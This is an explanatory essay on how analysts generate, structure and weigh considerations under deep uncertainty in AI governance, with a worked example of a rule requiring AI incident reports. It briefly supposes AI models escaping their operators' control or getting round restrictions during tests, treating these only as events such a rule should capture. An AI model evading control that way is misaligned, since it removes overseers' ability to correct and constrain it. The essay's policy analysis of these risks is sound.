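# Generating, structuring and weighing considerations under deep uncertainty in AI governance analysis

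## What does this skill consist of, and what makes uncertainty deep?

AI governance means shaping the norms, laws, policies and institutions that influence how AI systems affect society. Governments and the companies that build the systems both do some of this work. Much of the analysis behind it addresses open-ended questions about what somebody should do, such as whether a state should license developers or whether companies should slow their research. Evidence on such questions is thin, informed people disagree about them, and somebody usually has to decide before better evidence is available.

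A consideration is a fact, argument or possibility that bears on which answer is right or which option is best. For example, an analyst might study whether a government should start requiring AI developers to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a system escaping its operators' control. One consideration is that regulators know little about what happens inside the companies, and reports would tell them. Another is that a company cannot report what it has not found, so a duty to report might lead it to look less hard. The agency that receives the reports may also have nobody qualified to read them, and a detailed report could help a thief if it leaked.

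### Generating, structuring and weighing

Generating considerations means thinking of them. An analyst who never thinks of the incentive to stop looking will overrate the reporting rule, however careful they are at later stages.

Structuring means working out how the considerations relate to one another. For example, "the public will be safer" is mostly a consequence of "regulators will learn of dangers sooner", so an analyst who counts both has counted one benefit twice. The staffing problem is more a threat to the rule's main benefit than a separate drawback, because regulators won't learn of dangers from reports that nobody reads.

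Weighing means deciding how much each consideration should affect the conclusion. Someone with a complete and well-ordered list can still weigh it badly, for example by letting one vivid case study outweigh everything else.

Sam Clarke's *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023) describes this skill, drawing on interviews with people hiring at research organisations, policy think tanks and AI companies. All of them wanted people who could develop concrete policy proposals, and such people were scarce because the work requires an unusual pair of abilities. One is the tactical ability to work out which office could use which legal authority to put which rule in place. The other is what Clarke called high-level strategising about the net value of different policies, which means generating, structuring and weighing the considerations that matter for a policy's usefulness and feasibility. For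 example, if no legislature would pass a reporting rule, that counts against spending effort on it, however well the rule would work.

Some of the people hiring said that certain junior researchers needed to get better at breaking down complex questions. Another complaint was that juniors undervalue factual knowledge, such as how a given institution really makes decisions or how the United States came to regulate cybersecurity. This evidence is thin, because Clarke spoke to "a small number" of people, gave no count, and told readers to treat the remarks about junior researchers as anecdotal. The interviews describe what a few employers wanted and don't show that people with the skill give better advice.

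Employers had been looking for a similar skill for years. In 2017 Carrick Flynn, who recruited for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* that the field's main bottleneck was a shortage of people who could do "disentanglement research". This is research in an area so new that its core concepts, questions and methods are ill-defined, and it aims to turn tangled questions into ones that other researchers can answer. Flynn cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a model of someone good at it. Flynn admitted to having no idea how such people do it, and could offer newcomers little better advice than to read around, find a topic and "do magic". Flynn thought past success was the only good predictor of who would do it well.

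Two colleagues were more specific. Jade Leung suggested that a useful product might be a model of one corner of the field, showing its variables and the links between them, or a future scenario split into hypotheses that do not overlap and together cover every possibility. Ben Garfinkel suggested asking, for example, which scenarios for AI development are plausible and how their policy implications differ. Garfinkel wrote that with a good taxonomy of scenarios, people could begin to say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. Both suggestions are largely about structuring. Clarke's description is broader, and it makes the skill sound less like a gift, because people can practise listing considerations and checking the list for double counting.

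A fair objection to all of this is that AI policy runs through legislatures, agencies and companies, and clever outsiders who reason about such organisations from first principles tend to produce tidy schemes whose flaws are obvious to anyone who has worked in one. The complaint about missing facts in Clarke's interviews supports this objection. Flynn's post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", and its advice to hold off on most concrete policy until the strategic situation was clearer has aged badly. Clarke found that by 2023 opportunities for useful policies were arising more often, and employers wanted people who could use them.

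The nearest thing to a current statement of need is the director's note in the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of GovAI, a research organisation that analyses AI policy and trains people to work on it. The note describes decision-makers who often lack basic information about current AI systems, who lack a full picture of their policy options and the trade-offs between them, and whose institutions are short of expert staff. It does not list hiring criteria. The note is by Garfinkel, now GovAI's executive director, who also helped Flynn form the idea of disentanglement research and guided Clarke's project, which covered GovAI among other organisations. The accounts from 2017, 2023 and 2026 therefore agree partly because some of the same people contributed to them.

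### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Most later work starts from the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, people know the probabilities, either from the set-up, as with dice, or from a long run of similar cases, as with fire insurance. Under uncertainty in Knight's sense, they have no such basis, usually because the case is too unlike earlier ones. If a company gives a chatbot 10,000 test prompts of one type and gets a forbidden answer to 30 of them, it can treat the 0.3% failure rate on prompts of that type as a risk. Whether the chatbot's successor will help an amateur start an epidemic is uncertain in Knight's sense, because nobody has a run of similar cases to count.

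The usual definition of deep uncertainty goes back to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a book on long-term policy from the American research organisation RAND. As RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it, deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the forces in a system relate, the probabilities of the key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes.

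Two analysts who disagree about the reporting rule may have different models of its effects. One expects companies to learn from each other's accidents and concludes that the rule would make AI safer, while the other expects companies to stop looking for accidents and concludes that it would make AI more dangerous. They may instead share a model but disagree about probabilities. Both think the theft of a leading AI model would do great harm, but one puts the chance of a theft next year at 2% and the other at 40%. Or they may agree on the model and the probabilities but differ over values, if one would accept a year's delay to useful medical products in return for a small cut in the chance of catastrophe and the other would not.

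Knight's distinction concerns the information a person has, while the words "cannot agree" in this definition concern disagreement between people. Deep uncertainty can therefore exist even when each person feels quite sure of their own view, since a government that answers to all of them still has no agreed figure to work from. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, an article on planning, restates the definition and adds the boundaries of the system to the list. An analyst of the reporting rule faces that problem when deciding whether to include the rule's effects on developers abroad.

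Many questions in AI governance are uncertain but not deeply uncertain. GovAI, for example, compared the cost of building and running a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates, and found that the totals were similar. The data were sparse and the estimates provisional. But people broadly agree on what a cost is and how to add costs up, and better data would improve the answer.

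### Why experts on advanced AI disagree

Questions that depend on the future of AI itself are different. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), explains why experts disagree so much about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

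Some of the disagreement about AI timelines comes from wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasters also predict different events. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because one is predicting when a capability will first exist and the other when it will change the economy.

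People still disagree a good deal after they settle the definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They trace this to three cruxes, which are questions where a different answer would change someone's overall conclusion.

The capability crux is whether today's methods, with more computing power and data, will suffice for AGI or whether AGI needs fundamentally new ideas. Optimists about scale point out that performance has improved predictably as computing power has grown by several orders of magnitude. Doubters reply that current systems lack a working model of the world and fail on problems unlike their training data, and that good human-written text is running out.

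The diffusion crux is how fast AGI would transform the economy once it existed. The two sides can read the same evidence in opposite ways. When Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, AI had not yet shown up in aggregate productivity statistics. One would expect this if AI spreads slowly, but also early in a large transformation, because firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit from electricity. More figures of the same type will not decide between these readings, which is why this counts as a disagreement about models.

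The takeoff crux is how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. One view is that the improvement would take years and outsiders could watch it happen. Another is that AI systems would automate AI research and compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory before anyone outside noticed. A third is that shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight would hold progress back for a decade or more.

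The answers matter for policy, even for something as modest as the reporting rule. If the fastest progress happens inside laboratories, a rule that covers only products on sale will miss the incidents that matter most. Clarke's earlier overview, *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, similarly argues that if AI advances in a sudden jump, only a few actors are likely to matter much, and most of the value of governance will come from influencing them. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of policy exercises about AGI in which beliefs of this sort shaped participants' advice. Those who thought that AGI would reward whoever moved first called for a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes.

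People also disagree over values. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts may still reach different conclusions, because they weigh security against innovation differently. They also raise the possibility that the field is "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn that Flynn had also used in 2017. In such a field people lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, and more data alone may not end their disputes.

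Sarma and colleagues describe their work as a synthesis of public material, not a systematic review, and language models drafted most of the prose under human direction and checking. This is a reason to treat the details with some care, but it hardly affects the main point, since anyone can find these disagreements in the cited surveys and essays.

### Credence, odds and expected value

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. If an analyst has a credence of 0.6 that the reporting rule would reveal a hidden incident within a year, then a fair price to that analyst for a ticket that pays £1 if this happens is 60 pence (0.6 × £1), and their credence that it will not happen must be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Two people can hold different credences without either making an arithmetic mistake, because a credence describes a person's own state of belief.

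Odds express the same belief as a ratio, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey on whether AI would by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. In odds, the first figure is 0.81 ÷ 0.19, or about 4.3 to 1 in favour, and the second is 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43 to 1, so the two groups' odds differed by a factor of about ten.

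Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. GovAI's annual report summarises a worked case by its researcher Luca Righetti, in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That increase of 0.85 percentage points implies roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (0.0085 × 1.4 million ≈ 12,000). No actual year would look like the average, because in nearly all years nobody would die this way, and in a rare one more than a million people might.

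To get this figure, Righetti needed a model of how laboratory skill leads to an epidemic, a probability for each step, and a dollar value per life to convert the deaths into about $100 billion a year. People can dispute every one of these. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, reviewed the work and arrived at similar medians, though with high uncertainty throughout. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that analysis built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions in conditions like these. Analysts still disagree about whether to put numbers on such beliefs at all. Robust decision making, which Lempert helped develop, is an attempt to choose well without first agreeing on a single set of probabilities.

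## How can an analyst produce a wide set of considerations, and how much do people miss?

An analyst choosing between policies, with or without probabilities, can only take account of considerations that somebody has thought of. In experiments, people working unaided think of about half of what they later call relevant. Incomplete lists also tend to look complete to their readers.

### How much people leave out

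In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how many of their own objectives people miss when they list them for a decision they know well. An objective is something a person wants a decision to achieve, so it is one type of consideration. In the first study, 62 MBA students listed everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school, a choice they had all made recently. They then ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28 objectives and marked which of these matched something they had already written. On average, students ticked 13.6 objectives but had written down only 6.0 of them.

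Students missed objectives that they considered important, and about 71% had failed to name at least one of the objectives they then ranked in their top five. Students might have ranked their own ideas highly out of pride, so in a second study, of 70 executive MBA students, the researchers waited about a week before asking for rankings, when the students were less likely to remember which ideas were theirs. All but seven replied. The 70 students had missed an average of 7.7 of 14.3 relevant objectives, and 35% of participants had not named the one they ranked first.

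In a third study, 28 students choosing a summer internship still missed more than half of their objectives, even though they had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. On a nine-point importance scale, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 on average and the ones they had named 7.4.

The students were not simply approving every reasonable objective they saw. To check this, the researchers added to the rating stage an objective that no student had mentioned, the chance to mentor other employees, and it scored 2.9.

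The case closest to policy work comes from Seagate Technology, a maker of disc drives. Keeney interviewed 12 of its executives for about an hour each on what its new software business should achieve. Keeney prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, and each executive could correct their list afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the managers agreed as a group that it represented the business's objectives. The average executive had supplied 14 of them, or 36%. No objective came from more than nine of the 12, and just one executive mentioned being a good corporate citizen, the only objective that concerned society at large.

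These studies are about what people want, and Bond and colleagues point out that the studies offer no direct evidence that the omissions lead to worse decisions. A policy analyst also has to think of facts and causal possibilities, many of them outside their own experience. Analysts probably don't do much better at that than students do at listing their own wishes.

### Gaps that readers fail to notice

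A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice missing branches in a tree for a car that fails to start. They gave the detailed figures in a later paper, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

A group of 93 people saw the full tree, which had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused, and attributed 7.8 to "other". Another 29 people saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The first group had attributed 39 failures to those three, so the second group should have attributed 46.8 to "other", but they attributed only 14.0. They assigned most of the 39 failures to the remaining branches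 instead, and attributed 43.2 to the battery, compared with the first group's 26.4.

The researchers repeated the test on professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience and judged them almost as insensitive as lay people, but the mechanics did a little better than that suggests. Their figure for "other" rose from 6.0 to 21.5 when it should have reached 44.1, so they moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for the lay people who saw the same tree. Only 29 mechanics took part, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and lay people, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little.

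Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate what a fault tree leaves out. Roughly, these were availability (the missing causes may not come to mind), ambiguity (people may be unsure which causes belong under which branch) and credibility (people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important). An analyst who receives a ministry's impact assessment with five headings could make any of these mistakes, so it is safer to write one's own list before reading the headings.

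### Techniques for finding more

The easiest technique is to ask people to try again, provided they believe they have missed something. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), 295 MBA students listed their objectives for an internship and then each received one of six follow-up requests. The first lists averaged 6.4 objectives. In all but the first request below, the students also read that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives on a first attempt.

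| Follow-up request | Average number of objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add any that are missing (no message about omissions) | 0.55 |
| Think more deeply and add any | 2.77 |
| Add at least three | 3.08 |
| Add at least six | 3.90 |
| Add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Add any, using four categories | 3.56 |

Politely asking students to check their lists of objectives had almost no effect, and four in five added none. Telling them that they had probably missed about half of their objectives produced most of the improvement, and setting a high target helped further. The students rated the objectives they added as highly as their first ones. Bond and colleagues recommend trying to double the initial list.

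**Prompting by category** is meant to stop people from staying in one part of the subject. Bond and colleagues reanalyzed their business-school data and found that students named 2.6 objectives in the category they covered best and 0.6 in the one they covered worst, where an even spread would have given 1.8 and 1.4.

The evidence that categories help is mixed. In one experiment, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for a dissertation topic, then added 4.5 more under headings such as "personal objectives after graduating", but some of that gain came from having a second try. In another, with 158 MBA students, those given category headings from the start wrote longer lists than those given a blank page, but missed as many items on a master list. Students who started with four sample objectives did worse than either group, missing 10.8 items on average instead of 7.9. Examples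 seem to keep people thinking about similar items. Categories are therefore best used on a second attempt, and other people's lists after that.

**Listing considerations alone before meeting** has the longest experimental record. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) compared the ideas of groups that talked together with the pooled ideas of the same number of people working alone, counting duplicates once. The people working alone produced more ideas. The main reason was that only one member of a group can speak at a time, and people forget or drop ideas while they wait. When Diehl and Stroebe made people in separate rooms wait for one another to finish speaking, they produced fewer ideas too. Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991) pooled the experiments and found that talking groups did worse on both the quantity and quality of ideas.

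Meetings are still useful, since the Seagate executives together knew far more than any one of them did. Bond and colleagues suggest that each person first write a list alone and try to double it. The group then takes one item at a time from each person in turn, merges the duplicates, and only then discusses what is still missing.

**Imagining that the policy has failed** is usually called a premortem. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) popularised it in business. The leader tells the team that the plan has failed spectacularly, and everyone writes down possible reasons on their own. The team then collects the reasons one at a time and uses them to repair the plan. The method appeals partly because it gives people who had kept quiet about their doubts permission to voice them.

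Klein wrote that imagining an event has already occurred increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and many others have repeated the figure. The figure comes from an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). Collins, in *The premortem*, checked the claim against that experiment and found that people who treated the event as certain had given about 30% more reasons than people who treated it as possible. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so their results don't support the word "correctly".

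Better evidence on quality comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins summarises. They assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used conventional brainstorming and the others used the premortem, and a panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and caught more of the unexpected problems that had arisen in the real project. The experiment covered only about 20 teams and one engineering problem.

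The premortem also has side effects. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that it reduced overconfidence but led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems on government strategy, warn that the results may leak and undermine support for the plan, and that participants may use the exercise to weaken or delay it. They therefore ran theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. This protects candour, but nobody can later check which warnings the group ignored.

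**Arguing the opposite** means taking seriously the possibility that one's view is wrong. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence on whether it deters murder. Without guidance, people tended to accept the study that suited them and find fault with the other, and asking them to be fair and unbiased did little to change this. They became less biased when asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The experiment measured how people judge evidence, not how many ideas they have, so it is only indirect evidence that the technique helps people generate considerations. It may be more useful as evidence that a specific instruction can work better than a general appeal to be open-minded.

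### Prompt lists and people with different assumptions

AI governance has several ready-made lists that can serve as category prompts. The largest is the AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT first published in 2024 with 777 risks taken from 43 earlier documents. Updates in 2025 brought the total to more than 1,600. The repository sorts risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intended, and whether it came before or after deployment. It also sorts them by subject, into seven domains that range from discrimination to failures of AI systems themselves. The original documents covered an average of 34% of the repository's 23 narrower subjects, so they left out about as much as the executives at Seagate did. Because the repository lists only harms, it does not cover a policy's benefits, legal obstacles or cost.

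Asking people with different assumptions fills some of these gaps. An analyst with nobody suitable to ask can use Matthijs Maas's *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* (2022), which sets out 15 positions that differ in their assumptions about technology and politics, and consider what someone holding each position would notice. If the analyst is assessing a duty to report incidents, someone with the "containing" perspective, which aims to prevent or hold back dangerous AI, would ask whether a bad enough report could halt a project. Someone with the "adaptation-enabling" perspective would ask how easily the agency could rewrite its definitions. A "partisan", who wants a particular responsible developer to develop advanced AI first, would worry about slowing that developer down.

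In late 2022, Michael Aird and Max Räuker of the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked people working on AI governance how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, meaning changes in the world that might reduce the risks from AI, and 107 people replied. The list of goals is still a useful reminder of what else one could do with the same money. The ratings are less useful now, because the survey preceded the release of ChatGPT and respondents were judging what was feasible before most politicians had taken any interest in the subject.

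### A worked example: a duty to report incidents

Suppose a government proposes that companies training the most capable AI models must tell a national agency within two weeks if a model is stolen, escapes its operators' control, or contributes to a death or serious injury. An analyst starts with the four considerations already mentioned: earlier warning, the incentive to stop looking, the staffing problem and the danger of leaks.

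The analyst first goes through the **actors**, asking what each would see and want. A hospital that runs the model inside its own software will probably learn of an injury before the developer does, so a duty on developers alone would miss many harms. A company that has published a model for anyone to download may never hear what happens to the copies. The first person to notice a theft may be a junior engineer whose manager would prefer to say nothing, so the rule probably needs to protect employees who report.

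The analyst next lists the **causal steps** between the rule and a safer world. Something goes wrong, somebody notices, the company decides that the event counts, the agency receives and understands the report, the agency warns other developers, and they change what they do. Listing these steps helps the analyst notice the warning, which is easy to overlook. A useful report will contain trade secrets, and the agency may have no legal right to pass them to competitors, in which case the other developers learn nothing. Companies may also disagree about which events count. If a model gets round a restriction for ten minutes during a test, one company may call this a loss of control and another a bug.

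Thinking about **time** adds considerations on both sides. In the first months, nervous companies may send in hundreds of trivial reports. Later the total may rise because companies are complying better, and newspapers may take this as proof that AI is becoming more dangerous. The agency will need years of reports to see which accidents recur, and by then definitions written for this year's products may no longer fit. On the other hand, an agency that already knows whom to call at each company will be better placed to respond when a serious accident happens, even if the earlier reports taught it little.

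Then the analyst asks how people would **respond** to the rule. Companies might run their internal investigations through outside lawyers to keep the findings confidential. Injured people would demand the reports for use in court, so companies would write them less candidly. A thief could learn from a published report whether the victim had noticed the theft. Some careful companies might welcome the rule because it would impose the same costs on less careful rivals.

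For the **failure** prompt, the analyst imagines that three years from now the scheme has collapsed after a disaster. Perhaps someone had reported the same fault eight months earlier, but the report sat in a queue behind complaints about rude chatbots. Perhaps the company responsible was too small for the rule to cover. Preventing the first failure would require a way to sort urgent reports from the rest, and preventing the second would require a threshold based on what a model can do instead of the developer's size. Gandhi's finding is a reason to check that some stories blame the people who drafted the rule, not only hostile companies or an unsympathetic new government.

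The analyst should also imagine the opposite failure, in which the government dropped the proposal and regretted it. In the most plausible story, thieves stole a model from one company, the company kept quiet, and the thieves used the same method on a second company a few months later. That risk is one of the better arguments for the rule, but it was barely implied in the first list of four.

The last considerations are the **alternatives** to the rule. American pilots can report safety problems in confidence to a scheme run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. A similar scheme for AI might bring in reports of more incidents than a compulsory one. The government could also send inspectors or rely on journalists and voluntary disclosure. The benefit of the rule is only what it would reveal beyond these alternatives. Comparing the options also suggests an amendment that would let companies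 escape fines for an incident if they report it promptly, which would weaken their incentive to stop looking for incidents.

The list now has more than 20 items. Few of them required special knowledge, but someone who has worked in an accident-investigation agency would certainly add others. No set of prompts reliably produces a consideration that nobody has thought of yet.

### The cost of a long list

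A long list takes time to check and is tiring to read, and its length is weak evidence of careful thought now that a language model can produce one in seconds. It can also bias the conclusion. In a second fault-tree study, people who saw the full tree judged that a car was more likely to fail to start than people who saw the tree with missing branches did. Detailed lists of what might go wrong therefore make failure seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues add that merely discussing a remote hazard can make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence, and report that leading researchers on recombinant DNA soon regretted having raised the remote risk of contamination in public. An analyst who imagines how the reporting rule could fail, but not how things could go wrong without it, will probably end up too hostile to the rule. The remedy is to apply the same prompts to every option, including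 doing nothing.

An analyst can tell a relevant consideration from filler by asking what would change if it were true and what would change if it were false. "AI is advancing quickly" fails this test as it stands, because it makes the reporting rule seem both more urgent and more likely to go out of date. "The agency would need to revise its definitions every year, and the bill requires a new vote each time" passes because an analyst can check it and it suggests a specific amendment.

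An analyst can also test colleagues' ratings with a decoy, as Bond and colleagues did with the mentoring objective. Before asking colleagues to rate the list, the analyst adds a consideration that sounds reasonable but should hardly matter, such as the rule's effect on how AI companies recruit sales staff. If the decoy scores as high as the danger of a repeated theft, the analyst has little reason to trust the ratings.

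An item is filler, and can be cut, if it would change neither the choice nor the design of the policy even if it were certainly true. Improbable items can pass this test. The theft of a leading model next year, for example, may be unlikely and still be the main reason for having the rule.

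## Could a consideration nobody has listed reverse the conclusion?

Most omissions do limited damage. For example, an analyst who forgets that a reporting rule would take up some company staff time will overrate the rule slightly. But an omission can also make a bad policy look like a good one.

### Crucial considerations

In his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) used the term "crucial consideration" for one that would overturn a conclusion, rather than merely adjust it, if people took it into account. For people who want to maximise expected value, he defined it more narrowly as a consideration that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal, such as slowing a technology down.

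Bostrom gives the example of a hiker with a map and compass who fine-tunes the route and works out how much water to pour away to travel lighter. The hiker then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere and the care taken in reading it was wasted.

Crucial considerations can also come in sequences that point in alternating directions, which Bostrom calls deliberation ladders. In one example, I should vote to help the better candidate win. But a single vote almost never decides an election, so I should do something more useful. However, the result affects millions of people, so even a tiny chance of deciding it is reason enough to vote. But if the election is close enough for my vote to matter, about half the voters are backing the wrong candidate, so either the candidates are about equally good or voters' judgement is nearly worthless,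 which is again a reason not to vote. The ladder has ten steps, and Bostrom saw no reason to think that it ends there.

A second ladder asks whether to fund a powerful technology. Bostrom developed it for nanotechnology, partly from a book by the engineer Eric Drexler, and noted that the template could fit other technologies. If the technology is advanced AI, the first five steps are:

1. Fund it, because it will bring advances in medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
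2. Do not fund it, because it could also lead to new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because somebody will develop it anyway, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first.
4. Do not add funding, because the responsible developers are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare for the dangers.
5. Fund it heavily and at once, because nobody prepares seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts early takes longer to finish, which leaves more time for preparation.

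The recommendation has now reversed four times. Bostrom adds in his slides that opposing the funding would annoy the scientists whose help one needs to get safeguards adopted, which is a reason to keep quiet whatever one thinks of steps 1 to 5.

People in AI policy still use most of these arguments, but they are not equally good. Step 5, which recommends starting a large project early, no longer applies because large AI projects already exist. Steps 3 and 4 depend on who is ahead and by how much, which an analyst can investigate. A ladder also exaggerates how unstable the answer is, because the latest argument decides everything. The low chance of casting the deciding vote makes voting less valuable, but it doesn't cancel the reason to vote. An analyst who weighed all five funding arguments together might find that the total moved much less than the ladder suggests.

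An unlisted consideration could still reverse the conclusion of any weighing. Suppose an analyst values a policy at +10 on the considerations listed so far, and thinks there is a 30% chance that an undiscovered one would make it −10. The expected value is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. This is still positive, and would fall to zero only if the chance of a reversal were 50%. An analyst who can estimate that chance can therefore carry on with the analysis. Much of the philosophical literature is about cases where nobody can estimate it.

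### Simple and complex cluelessness

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), starts with someone who helps an old lady across a road. This delays both of them by a few seconds, which changes whom they pass on the way home and, eventually, which children other people conceive. Everything those children do is then an effect of helping. These effects almost certainly outweigh the help itself, and they will not neatly cancel out, even if each is as likely to be good as bad. Similarly, in a random walk, where each step is equally likely to go forwards or backwards, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps.

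Greaves nevertheless thinks this case, which she calls simple cluelessness, is harmless. Helping might lead to the birth of a future dictator, but it is equally plausible that walking past would. Someone deciding whether to help should give the two possibilities equal credence, so such unforeseeable effects don't change the difference in expected value between helping and walking past.

This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal credence when there is no more evidence for one than for another. Applied without limits, the principle gives contradictory answers. If I know only that a book has a single-colour cover, I could give red a probability of a half by dividing the possibilities into red and not red, or a tenth by dividing them into ten colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since the statistics behind medical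 trials depend on one. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later discussion note, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

In complex cluelessness, there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one action would tend to be much better than those of another, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but that also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetric, so the principle of indifference does not apply.

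Licensing AI developers seems to be a complex case too. It might make careful testing normal across the industry, or it might drive research to countries with no testing, and the evidence for these two effects is very different in kind. Greaves points out that governments face the same kind of case when they decide whether to go to war or raise taxes. Few people find those decisions paralysing, and Greaves leaves open whether the worry about charity is an overreaction or has some other source.

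### When the expected value runs from negative to positive

Complex cluelessness can be described with an imprecise credence, which represents a belief as a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. Suppose for simplicity that the duty to report AI incidents has one of two effects. It lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2 in 1,000 if companies learn from one another's accidents, or raises it by 1 in 1,000 if they respond by looking less hard for problems. With a credence of *p* in the first effect, the expected reduction is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, in parts per thousand.

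An analyst with a single credence of 0.4 gets +0.2 and supports the rule. Another analyst thinks the evidence can't narrow the credence beyond a range of 0.2 to 0.6, and so gets a range of answers. The last column adds a small, certain benefit worth 0.1.

| Credence that companies learn | Value of the rule | Value with the small benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| 0.33 | 0 | +0.1 |
| 0.6 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

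Having no rule scores zero at every probability in the range, so the rule is worse at one end and better at the other. If the analyst ranks one option above another only when it does better at every probability in the range, neither option ranks higher. The options are not tied, because the small benefit would break a tie but here leaves them unranked.

In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), Andreas Mogensen applies this test, known as the maximality rule, to a seemingly easy choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a seriously ill child's wish. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation can do as much good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. But saving lives also affects population, economic growth and the environment, which in turn very slightly change the chance of human extinction.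 If extinction would destroy an enormous amount of future value, even a tiny change in its probability outweighs the lives saved directly, and nobody knows whether saving lives raises or lowers that probability. Mogensen concludes that someone who cares only about the overall good need not prefer the malaria charity.

The argument works only if the range of credences includes some on which Make-A-Wish comes out ahead. Mogensen, who admits to having no proof that it does, appeals to intuition, and is even inclined to think the usual ranking of charities is right, without knowing how to defend it. Mogensen is also doubtful about efforts to reduce extinction risks from AI, because there is no good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims and we shouldn't expect any. This claim about evidence is only partly true of AI governance. A government could learn within a few years whether a reporting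 rule leads companies to fix faults, though it will never observe the rule's effect on the next million years.

Imprecise credences also have an awkward consequence, which Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose my credence in some claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. One bet pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet's expected value ranges from negative to positive, so the maximality rule lets me refuse the first and then the second, and forgo the $5. Defenders of imprecise credences have to explain what is wrong with refusing both bets when each refusal was acceptable.

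### Unawareness

Greaves and Mogensen mostly discuss effects that people have thought of but cannot weigh. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) focuses on possibilities that nobody has thought of, or that people have thought of only in outline. For example, "AI takes over" is an outline that covers both a future in which humans get nothing and one in which they keep a comfortable share of the universe.

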